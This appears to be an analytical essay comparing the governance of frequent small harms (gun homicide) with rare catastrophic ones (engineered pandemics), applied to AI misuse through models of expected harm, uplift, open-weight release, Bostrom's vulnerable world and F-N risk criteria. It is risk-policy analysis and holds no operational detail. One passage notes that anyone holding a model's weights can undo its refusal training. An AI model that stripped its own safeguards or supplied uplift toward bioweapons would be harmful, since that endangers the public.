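# Governing Widespread Small Harms and Rare Large Harms from Technology and AI

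## Two kinds of risk and the terms needed to compare them

Technologies that people can use to hurt one another differ in whether the harm comes from many small incidents or a few very large ones. Millions of people own handguns, and a small share of them each hurt one person or a few. With nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the danger is a handful of events, any one of which could kill more people than years of ordinary violence. Governments control these two kinds of risk very differently. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the comparison pressing because one general-purpose system can help with fraud, hacking and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and it is not obvious which kind of control suits it.

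### A year of gun deaths and a pandemic that has not happened

Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* reports 44,447 gun deaths in the United States in 2024, including 27,593 suicides and 15,364 homicides, or about 42 homicides a day. Mass shootings, even on a broad definition, killed 510 people. The yearly total changes slowly, so last year's deaths give a rough estimate of next year's. Annual gun homicides have stayed between 10,801 and 20,958 since 1979. The overall rate was 12.8 gun deaths per 100,000 people in 2024, and USAFacts' *How many people die from gun-related injuries in the each month?* gives a preliminary rate of 12.0 for 2025.

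No one has ever deliberately started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, so that risk can only be estimated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, though most participants had not expected it until after 2030. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number that past trends would predict) from 2020 to 2023, which gives a sense of how bad one pandemic can be.

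The most practical difference between the two cases is the available evidence. Gun deaths are recorded in a long series of death certificates, so a government can change a law, track deaths and change the law again. For the pandemic, it has to rely on expert judgement, and the first real observation could be an event that kills millions of people. A contagious pathogen also keeps killing after the attacker has finished, in places the attacker has never been, whereas a shooting has no new victims once the gunman stops.

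A technology's risk profile is the way its total harm divides between frequent small incidents and rare large ones. Gun homicide is a widespread small harm because many people can each do limited damage, and the total comes from the number of incidents. Engineered pandemics are a rare large harm because most of the expected damage comes from a few very destructive events that may not have happened yet. "Small" describes the size of a single incident, not the total harm or the loss to a family.

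### Incidents, severity and expected harm

An incident is one act of misuse and the harm it causes, such as one shooting or one release of a virus. A release that infects half the world still counts as one incident. Frequency is the number of incidents in a period, usually a year. Severity is the damage one incident does, measured in deaths or money.

Counting incidents is difficult because the total depends on how an incident is defined. For 2024, the FBI recorded 24 "active shooter" incidents with 23 deaths, according to Pew Research Center. The Gun Violence Archive, which includes any shooting in which four or more people are hit, listed 502 mass shootings. AI incidents are defined even more loosely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to consequences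 such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property.

That definition covers much besides deliberate misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, separates malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Deliberate misuse is the main concern in deciding who should have access to a technology, because keeping a tool from would-be attackers does little to prevent it from malfunctioning when other people use it. Accidents and loss of human control over AI matter to that decision only where an argument about access depends on them. Among gun deaths, homicides are the closest match to deliberate misuse. Suicides are more numerous, but in a suicide the person with the gun is also the victim.

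Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome over a year multiplied by its severity, added up across all outcomes. This puts frequent and rare incidents in the same unit. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example. Suppose AI systems increased by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

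Twelve thousand is not far below the number of American gun homicides in 2024. But the homicides happen every year, while such an epidemic, at a yearly probability of 1.0%, would be absent in about 99 years out of 100. People disagree about whether equal expected harm deserves equal effort.

The number of expected deaths from a rare event also depends heavily on how severe we assume the event would be. If the epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute survey killed exactly 100,000 people, a 0.3% chance would come to 300 expected deaths a year. If its death toll matched the excess deaths during the COVID-19 years, the same chance would come to about 66,000 a year. Both assumptions are defensible because epidemics have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the total death toll.

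### Holders, dual use and chokepoints

A holder is a person or group able to use a capability from start to finish. Someone with a loaded pistol is a holder, but someone who has downloaded the genetic sequence of a virus and cannot grow the virus is not. The number of holders varies enormously between technologies. Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that millions of Americans own guns, while nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. Frequency depends on how many holders there are and how likely each is to misuse the capability.

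A technology is dual use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. Medicinal chemists use AI models to search for new drugs, but researchers who used one such model to search for toxins instead found more than 40,000 potential ones, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell give this example in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. Simple bans on dual-use technology also block its good uses, as a ban on this model would stop the drug search.

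A chokepoint is a visible step, requiring something scarce, that anyone trying to cause the harm must take. For an atomic bomb, that step is obtaining several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to cause a nuclear explosion, so a government would have to confiscate window panes to prevent such explosions. Firearms have no equally narrow chokepoint, because finished guns are ordinary commercial goods.

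### Hosted models, open-weight models and uplift

An AI model's capabilities come largely from its weights, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Control over a model therefore depends largely on who has a copy of its weights.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights private and users send requests over the internet, through a chat application or from their own software. Because every request passes through computers that the provider controls, the provider can refuse some requests, look for suspicious patterns, close an account and fix a fault for all users at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Users can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. Bengio and colleagues lay out seven grades of access, from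 models that no outsider can use to unconditional releases of weights, data and code, so the distinction between hosted and open-weight models is only one of several, though it is the most important.

Releasing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent in two ways. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training with some further training, or delete the code that filters the model's answers. Release is also irreversible. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which will deter many casual misusers, but copies on private drives remain. Open weights also have large benefits. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and open weights let researchers without that much money study it, look for its flaws or adapt it to a neglected language. They also let people with confidential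 data use a model without sending the data elsewhere. Hosting a model without releasing its weights doesn't permanently prevent these kinds of misuse, since a thief who copied the weights would gain everything that an open release provides.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. For example, using invented numbers, if five people in a hundred could complete a task with an internet search and fifteen could with a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. In an uplift study, one group works with the model and another with the internet alone, and researchers compare the results. Laws and treaties restrict testing of the real task for biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute a harmless one of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria. It remains uncertain how well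 success at the substitute predicts success at the real task.

The choice of baseline also matters. A new open-weight model may look harmless compared with last year's models because it adds little to what they already offered, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of such small additions can add up to a large increase in total risk.

### Where control can act

Controls can affect who holds a capability, how often holders misuse it, how much damage each misuse does, and how well victims recover. All four kinds of control apply to fake sexual images of real people. A developer can block its image generator from producing sexual pictures and decline to publish the model's weights, so that fewer people hold the capability. The prospect of prosecution deters some of those who still have it. Social media companies can limit the damage by detecting the pictures and stopping their spread,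 and legal or other remedies can help victims recover.

The example comes from Anderljung and Hazell, who divide misuse into three stages: gaining the capability, harmful misuse, and the response afterwards. They include both punishment and remedy in the last stage, but it helps to separate them because punishment is meant to deter future offenders, while a remedy helps the person already harmed.

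They also say that measures earlier in the chain interfere more with legitimate use. A rule that forbids a language model to write anything about violence will stop some threats, but it will also prevent a novelist from using the model to write a violent scene, whereas taking down a particular threat does not affect the novelist. They therefore prefer later measures where those are enough. They see the strongest case for restricting access where the possible harm is very severe, later measures work poorly, or the restriction can be narrow enough to spare most legitimate users.

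An engineered pandemic meets the first two of those conditions. The threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who is willing to die, and no remedy can help the people killed. The remaining options are to keep the number of holders small and to limit the damage of a release, for instance through better detection of new diseases, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and less transmission indoors. These protections are part of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm whoever causes it. The World Internet Conference makes a similar division. It prioritizes prompt response and containment for harms that occur often and spread fast. It calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds fixed in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

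### A scale with two ends

"Modest" and "extreme" capabilities are the ends of a scale, and most technologies lie between them. A technology's position depends on how much harm one incident does and how easily someone can cause it. Bostrom varies these two factors separately in three hypothetical cases. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year, terrorism would become a much graver threat, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough. In the third case, anybody can make a city-destroying bomb at the kitchen sink. No single bomber could end civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city, and the combined harm would be as bad.

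A technology can be both widespread and terribly destructive, like the kitchen-sink bomb, so the two profiles do not cover every case. A single technology can also have both profiles in different uses. General-purpose AI may be an example, since its use in scams is well documented, while its contribution to biological weapons is still uncertain.

Technologies move along the scale. A stronger version raises severity, as when the hydrogen bomb followed the atomic bomb. A cheaper or simpler version increases the number of people who can use it, even if each incident does no more damage than before. Combining technologies can do both. Specialised software for designing proteins or toxins once required an expert user, but Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, that can now operate such software and some laboratory equipment on instructions in ordinary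 language. It is still unclear how much this raises the risk from novices, and testing each tool separately could miss any increase. A vaccine or a software repair can move a technology in the other direction by making an old attack much less damaging, even if just as many people can attempt it.

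## How the number of people with a capability turns into expected harm

The expected harm from a technology in one year is the number of holders, times the chance that a holder misuses it that year, times the damage one misuse does. If holders differ, the expected harm is the sum of each holder's chance of misuse times the damage their misuse would do. Two technologies with similar totals can look completely different to the people living with them.

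### Two worked cases

The first hypothetical technology resembles a handgun. Ten million people have it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person with it. The second resembles an engineered virus. A thousand people have it, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of releasing it, but a release kills ten million people.

| | Handgun-like case | Virus-like case |
|---|---|---|
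| Holders | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of misuse per holder | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths per incident | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected incidents per year | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a decade with no incident | practically zero | about 99% |

The expected number of deaths from the virus is ten times higher, but most people would never see any sign of it. Each holder has a 0.999999 probability of getting through a year without a release. The probability that a thousand holders all get through a decade without one is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. Over a century, it is still about 90%.

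Suppose a government tries to reduce both harms. In the handgun case, a law that prevents 10% of the killings cuts the yearly total from 1,000 to 900. Chance alone typically moves such a total by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a fall of 100 stands out even after one year. Comparing the five years before the law with the five years after leaves little doubt, because the law prevents 500 killings, while chance would typically shift the difference between the two totals by about 100. Real totals are less predictable than this, since one killing can provoke another and the causes of violence change. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with places where the law stayed the same, but they do have data to compare.

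In the virus case, a policy that halves the risk raises the chance of a decade without a release from 99.0% to 99.5%. After such a decade, someone who started out thinking the policy was equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing would be 50.1% confident that it had worked. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 6,000 years without a release. A release, which would kill ten million people, would only double the odds that the policy had done nothing, because a release is twice as likely if the policy did nothing as if it worked.

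A period without a release is also weak evidence about how large the risk was to begin with. Even if the yearly chance of a release were 26%, one decade in twenty would pass without any. A government has to study the parts of the formula separately rather than rely on the death toll. It can estimate how many people can complete each step and count thefts, failed attempts and near misses, which happen more often than the catastrophe itself. This evidence is weaker than a death toll because someone still has to judge how often a near miss would have become a disaster.

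The number of holders can change faster than the other two factors. If the virus became easy enough for a million people to make, and they were no more malicious than the first thousand, the expected number of releases would rise from one every thousand years to one every year.

### The time to the first catastrophe

When a single incident is bad enough, the total over many years matters less than how long it takes for the first one to happen. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) models this wait to try to explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. It assumes that E people or groups each control a means of ending civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of using it in any given year, independently of the rest. The model stops at the first use. The same equations apply to other endpoints, such as a virus that kills ten million people.

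One holder refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. All of them refrain with probability (1 − P)^E, and they keep it up for y years with probability

(1 − P)^(Ey).

The median time to the first catastrophe is the value of y at which this probability equals one half. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is approximately −P, so the median is about ln 2/(EP), or 0.7/(EP). If a thousand people have the capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median is roughly 690 years.

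The median time to catastrophe understates the urgency of such a risk. The chance of catastrophe reaches 5% after about a fourteenth of the median time and 1% after about a seventieth, which here means 51 years and ten years. Sotos suggests planning around these shorter periods, for example by comparing the time to a 1% chance with the time it takes to develop a defence. All these times are shorter if the number of holders, E, grows. With growth of 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

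To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for scientific publications from 2008 to 2015 filed under "genetic techniques". He found 585,004, with about 1.56 million distinct author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more publications. He used this last group to represent the people who could exploit a civilisation-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) then assigned each of 180,000 such people a one in a million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which gives civilisation a median survival time of 3.8 years.

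### Does the 3.8-year figure hold up?

An EP of 0.18 means a 16% chance of catastrophe each year and only a 17% chance of a decade without one. No engineered plague occurred from 2016 to 2025, the decade after Sotos's publication count. This counts against the figure but doesn't refute it, since things with a 17% chance happen fairly often. The median estimate from biosecurity specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also counts against it. They put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, even for an epidemic of only 100,000 deaths. To get 0.3% a year from 180,000 holders, P would have to be about one in 60 million.

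The weakest part of the estimate is probably the headcount. Sotos defines a holder as someone with the "full stack", meaning the ability to make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He applies this strictly to nuclear weapons. Many people know roughly how a bomb works, yet he puts E for Earth at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Authorship of a paper on genetic techniques is a far looser test, because the paper may list a statistician, a doctor who supplied samples and a professor who has not done lab work in years, and each may depend on the others for the rest of the work. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and that some authors publish under more than one name. The count also misses some people, such as technicians and industry scientists who seldom publish, but they seem unlikely to offset the overcount.

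The biologist Kevin Esvelt gets a very different number by counting the actors who have a working weapon now. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knows, no actor had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but he expected thousands to have access in the near future. An attacker needs to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and have an infectious sample of it. Many people may be able to obtain a sample, but nobody is known to have identified such a virus. Esvelt feared that research programmes to identify these viruses would supply the missing knowledge and increase proliferation at least a hundredfold. A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he expected tens of thousands of skilled people to be able to find the necessary information within a decade.

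E can therefore stay at zero for years while laboratory skills spread, then jump to thousands when one missing fact is published. Sotos's figure of 180,000 is best read as a guess at how high E might jump, not as a count of people who could cause a plague today.

He also counts the people who would have enough money for an attack, rather than enough knowledge. If an attack needed $1 billion for staff and equipment, 2,755 people and families could afford it. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the median time to the first attack would be 251 years. At $10 billion, 228 people and families could afford it. The median differs between 3.8 and 251 years entirely because he changes his assumption about what an attacker would find hardest to get.

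### Motive, skill and the one determined holder

Multiplying the number of skilled people by an average rate of malice assumes that skill and malice are unrelated, which is doubtful. In a warning quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. But he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unskilled, and suggests that they might gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier.

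If that is right, the people who already have a dangerous skill are safer than average, and those who acquire it with help may be much more dangerous. In an invented example, 180,000 biologists each have a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so the median time to catastrophe is about 39 years. If 1,000 more people gain the same capability and each has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the median drops to about six years, although the number of people with the capability has grown by less than 1%. Expected harm therefore depends on who gains the capability as well as how many people have it.

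As an extreme case, Sotos supposes that one of the 2,755 rich people and families is a determined attacker with a 15% chance per year of ending civilisation. The median time until civilisation ends falls from 251 years to 4.2. That one attacker poses about as much risk as 160,000 ordinary holders of the capability. Taking the capability away from half of the others would add about two weeks to the median, whereas finding and stopping the attacker would restore it to 251 years.

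Sotos points out that a holder with P equal to 1 makes catastrophe certain within the year. But P is the chance of succeeding, not just of trying. In the model, the technology never fails once triggered and nobody intervenes, whereas real attackers make mistakes and attract attention. Someone who is certain to try but has a 1% chance of succeeding has a P of 0.01, which is still ten thousand times the ordinary value.

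If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, one more holder raises the total yearly chance by almost exactly one in a million, whether there are already 3,000 holders or 30,000. The median time to catastrophe can still make extra holders look harmless. With 3,000 holders, the median is 231 years, and one more ordinary holder shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000, one more shortens it by less than seven hours, only because the median is already much shorter. Sotos uses this smaller effect to argue that a hostile superintelligence would add little danger to a world in which many humans can already end civilisation. The yearly chance is the more sensible guide for deciding whether to let one more person have the capability.

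### Differences between holders and uncertainty about all of them

Sotos writes that any model with a spread of values around the average P gives lower survival than his own, and that his short survival times are therefore a best case. His claim holds for one kind of spread but not another.

Suppose the spread describes real differences between holders. If two holders each have a 10% chance of misusing the capability, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, the average is the same, but the chance that neither misuses it is 80%. Differences between holders therefore lower the chance of survival, as Sotos says, but the effect is tiny when every holder's P is small and becomes serious only when someone's P is large.

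All holders might instead share one P whose value nobody knows. With 180,000 holders and P known to be one in a million, the probability of surviving ten years is 17%. If P is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the probability of survival is 100% in the first case and about 3% in the second, which averages to 51%. Uncertainty about a shared P therefore raises the overall probability of survival, and Sotos's figure is then close to a worst case.

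This is because extra danger does less and less damage to a civilisation that is already likely to fail, while a low P helps a civilisation for as long as it lasts. Little of the benefit comes early. In the first year, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if P is uncertain and 16% if it is known, so not knowing P is a poor reason to relax today.

In this case, after ten quiet years, the probability that P is zero has risen from 50% to 97%. We can rule out very high risks quickly from experience, but we learn almost nothing that way about low yearly risks, like the 0.1% in the virus case.

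### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Sotos assumes that a civilisation-ending technology exists and asks how long people would leave it unused. Bostrom asks whether there is such a technology left to discover. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people can't uninvent a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

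His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

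Bostrom calls the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery "easy nukes". He calls the small bomb and the pathogen that five people could make in a year "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom". Civilisation might survive moderately easy nukes, but not the other two. From this he concludes that a technology can be devastating either by making moderate harm, which can include the loss of a city, extremely easy to cause, or by making extreme harm moderately easy to cause.

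In the expected-harm formula, many smaller attacks can add up to the same harm as one very large attack. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be more than about 8,000 people worldwide. With bio-doom, one team could kill 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. With bombs that each killed a million, 1,200 people from the residual would have to succeed, but they would not need to coordinate.

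Bostrom calls this a type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is destructive enough, and easy enough to use, for the apocalyptic residual to make civilisational devastation extremely likely while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. A type-2b vulnerability needs no such people. It exists when, at some level of technology and under the same default condition, a great many actors have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. His example is a version of global warming in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees. Nobody who drives a car wants that outcome. Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1% of one's income might be enough to tempt half of humanity into such an action. (His other types cover powerful states with reasons to strike first, and inventions that cause a disaster by accident.)

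In the formula, type-1 has a tiny probability of misuse per holder and great severity, while type-2b has billions of holders, a high probability of misuse and almost no severity per act. Appealing to ordinary interests, with taxes or fines, can work against type-2b because ordinary interests drive it, but it doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Handgun violence fits neither type because it kills far less than 15% of the population. Most widespread small harms also fall far below that threshold, and the hypothesis doesn't cover how to handle them.

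Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many people in that residual it would take to devastate civilisation with an unknown technology. It might be one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving would prevent the devastation in about 5% to 10% of cases.

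This is consistent with Sotos's model, even though halving P there doubles the median survival time, because the effect on the chance of any catastrophe depends on how many are expected. If 20 are expected in a century, halving P leaves ten, and at least one is still practically certain, though the first would tend to come later. If 0.1 are expected, halving P cuts the chance of any from about 10% to 5%. Reducing malice is thus most useful where the risk is already low or where there are few holders. Bostrom makes an exception for one case with few holders, the first years after a discovery, when perhaps only people in certain laboratories can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the danger and allow time for other measures.

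Bostrom sees only two remedies that would cover most vulnerabilities: near-perfect preventive policing and much stronger global governance. The policing might involve everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor continuously. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he leaves open whether these remedies would be worth their dangers. One danger is that a despotic government could use such a surveillance system to make itself permanent.

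### Replies from Hanson and Nielsen

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving in the direction Bostrom describes. He has not seen a data series showing that guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people say they do. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg looked at an index of the killing power of weapons, which climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon have about equal killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

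This is good evidence for guns and bombs, because attacks are frequent enough to show a trend. It is also evidence against any claim that vast numbers of people can already end civilisation. It is much weaker evidence against the virus-like case, because the record would show no increase until the first release. Cost per death is also a poor guide to a contagious pathogen, which copies itself and spreads without a support team.

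Hanson also argues that unlikely disasters may be a poor basis for policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases lead to bad laws. For every extreme scenario that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, such as a world government that goes wrong, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. Bostrom considers the downsides of his remedies well known, so he says almost nothing about them. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for new dangers. That seems fair, particularly because the remedies would apply everywhere and be hard to undo.

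The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. He sees the two as ends of a range. Where someone stands on it depends largely on whether they think "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He complains that most technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

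Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way. A cheap invention that killed everybody would show that such inventions are possible, but not that they were nearly inevitable, and no one can survey all future technologies. How dangerous a technology is also depends on its surroundings. Fire is less of a threat in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have.

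Nielsen does think knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of it would sound absurd. But a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might start a blaze that burned across the whole surface. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example proves nothing about Earth, but it does show how a single discovery could lead to disaster even in a civilisation with a long, safe history.

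Nielsen recoils from Bostrom's tags and suspects there are other remedies, though he doesn't name one. He asks whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees, so that it detected preparations for mass killing while leaving people at least as free and private as they are now. He is encouraged by how little effort has gone into this. Most surveillance systems have served the people who run them, with little outside oversight and no competition, so there may be easy improvements to make. However, he offers no design, and for a pathogen like the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", the system would have to catch every team that tried.

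## Weighing one large loss against many small ones

Expected harm is the same for a thousand deaths in one disaster as for a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents, but many safety rules treat them differently. Britain's railways have valued preventing one crash that kills four people more highly than preventing four deaths one at a time, and recent AI laws apply only to harms above a certain size. To judge such rules, it helps to know how much of the total harm the largest incidents cause. Terrorism is a useful example because the record contains thousands of attacks of very different sizes.

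### How much of the harm comes from the largest attacks

One database lists 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. The average attack killed about four people, but the one on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths recorded. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, compare this with human height, which varies little from its average. If Americans' heights had a similarly lopsided distribution with the same average, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

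Under a power law, the probability that an attack kills x people is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, fitted a power law to 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, they estimated α at 2.4, give or take 0.1. The number of attacks that kill at least N people then falls in proportion to N^(−1.4), so attacks that kill at least 100 make up only 4% of those that kill at least ten, but account for 40% of the deaths in that group.

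If the power law held exactly, the worst fraction q of these attacks would account for a fraction q^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the deaths. With α at 2.4, the worst 1% would account for 0.01^(0.4/1.4), or about 27%. This share is sensitive to the exponent, and would be 22% with α at 2.5 and 35% with α at 2.3.

When α is exactly 2, attacks that kill at least 100 people are only ten times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and the same holds for each further tenfold increase. Attacks that kill between 10 and 100 people then cause as many deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Adding up these ranges gives a total that grows without limit, so a power law has no finite mean when α is 2 or less. Clauset and Woodard found an α of 1.93 for international attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries. No attack can kill more people than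 are alive, so the true average is finite. But our estimate of it depends heavily on the worst attack we think possible, and the average of past attacks will usually be too low.

Clauset and Woodard also asked whether 11 September was a freak event. They removed it from the record, drew 10,000 random sets of attacks from the rest (allowing repeats), and fitted a power law to each set. On average, the fitted curves gave a 30% chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 people or more in those forty years, even though the next largest attack, a truck bombing in Sinjar in Iraq, had killed only about 500. Letting the starting point of the power law vary raised the estimate to 35%. Two other types of curve fitted the record about as well and gave 11% and 19%. Even the lowest of these estimates is too high for such an attack to count as a freak event.

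For 2012 to 2021, their models put the chance of another attack that large at 19% to 46% if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and at 4% to 12% if they fell to 400. They infer that making terrorism less common would also make a catastrophic attack less likely. If so, the same policing reduces both the frequent small harm and the rare large one, and a government need not choose between them.

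Like the weapons data in Hanson's reply to Bostrom, the curve fitted to past attacks is better evidence about guns and bombs than about an engineered virus. Chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare, so they have had little influence on the curve. The method also assumes that the process behind the attacks doesn't change.

### F-N lines

Regulators of chemical plants also have to judge accidents that are much worse than any they have seen. One of their tools is the F-N curve, which shows, for each number N, how many accidents per year are expected to kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic. The regulator draws a criterion line on the chart and treats a plant's risk as intolerable if its curve goes above the line.

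Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets one point on such a line. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political judgement about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk from the installations, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

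To judge other death tolls, a regulator has to choose a slope for the line. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it has to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths (N or more) | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
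| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |

The engineer Niels Peter Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that every single event on a line with a slope of −1 carries the same risk, measured as frequency times deaths. Fifty deaths at a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 and 500 deaths at 1 in 50,000 both give 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the line instead has a slope of −2 and starts from the same limit for 50 deaths, the limit for 500 deaths is 0.001 expected deaths a year, so each death in the larger accident counts ten times as much.

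The slope of the limit line can also change which accidents a regulator works on. Clauset and Woodard's exponent of 2.4 gives terrorism an F-N curve with a slope of −1.4. Suppose a hazard with a curve of that shape sits exactly at the limit for 50 deaths. If the limit line has a slope of −1, the hazard's smaller incidents are too frequent and its larger ones are acceptable, while a slope of −2 reverses those judgments.

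Engineered epidemics would fail either test. The Forecasting Research Institute survey's 0.3% forecast for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 30,000 times the limit in the table for a slope of −1. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the limit applies to a single site and the forecast to the whole world. But even if all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were at the limit for 100,000 deaths, their combined frequency would be about 1 in 7,000 a year, or about a twentieth of the forecast.

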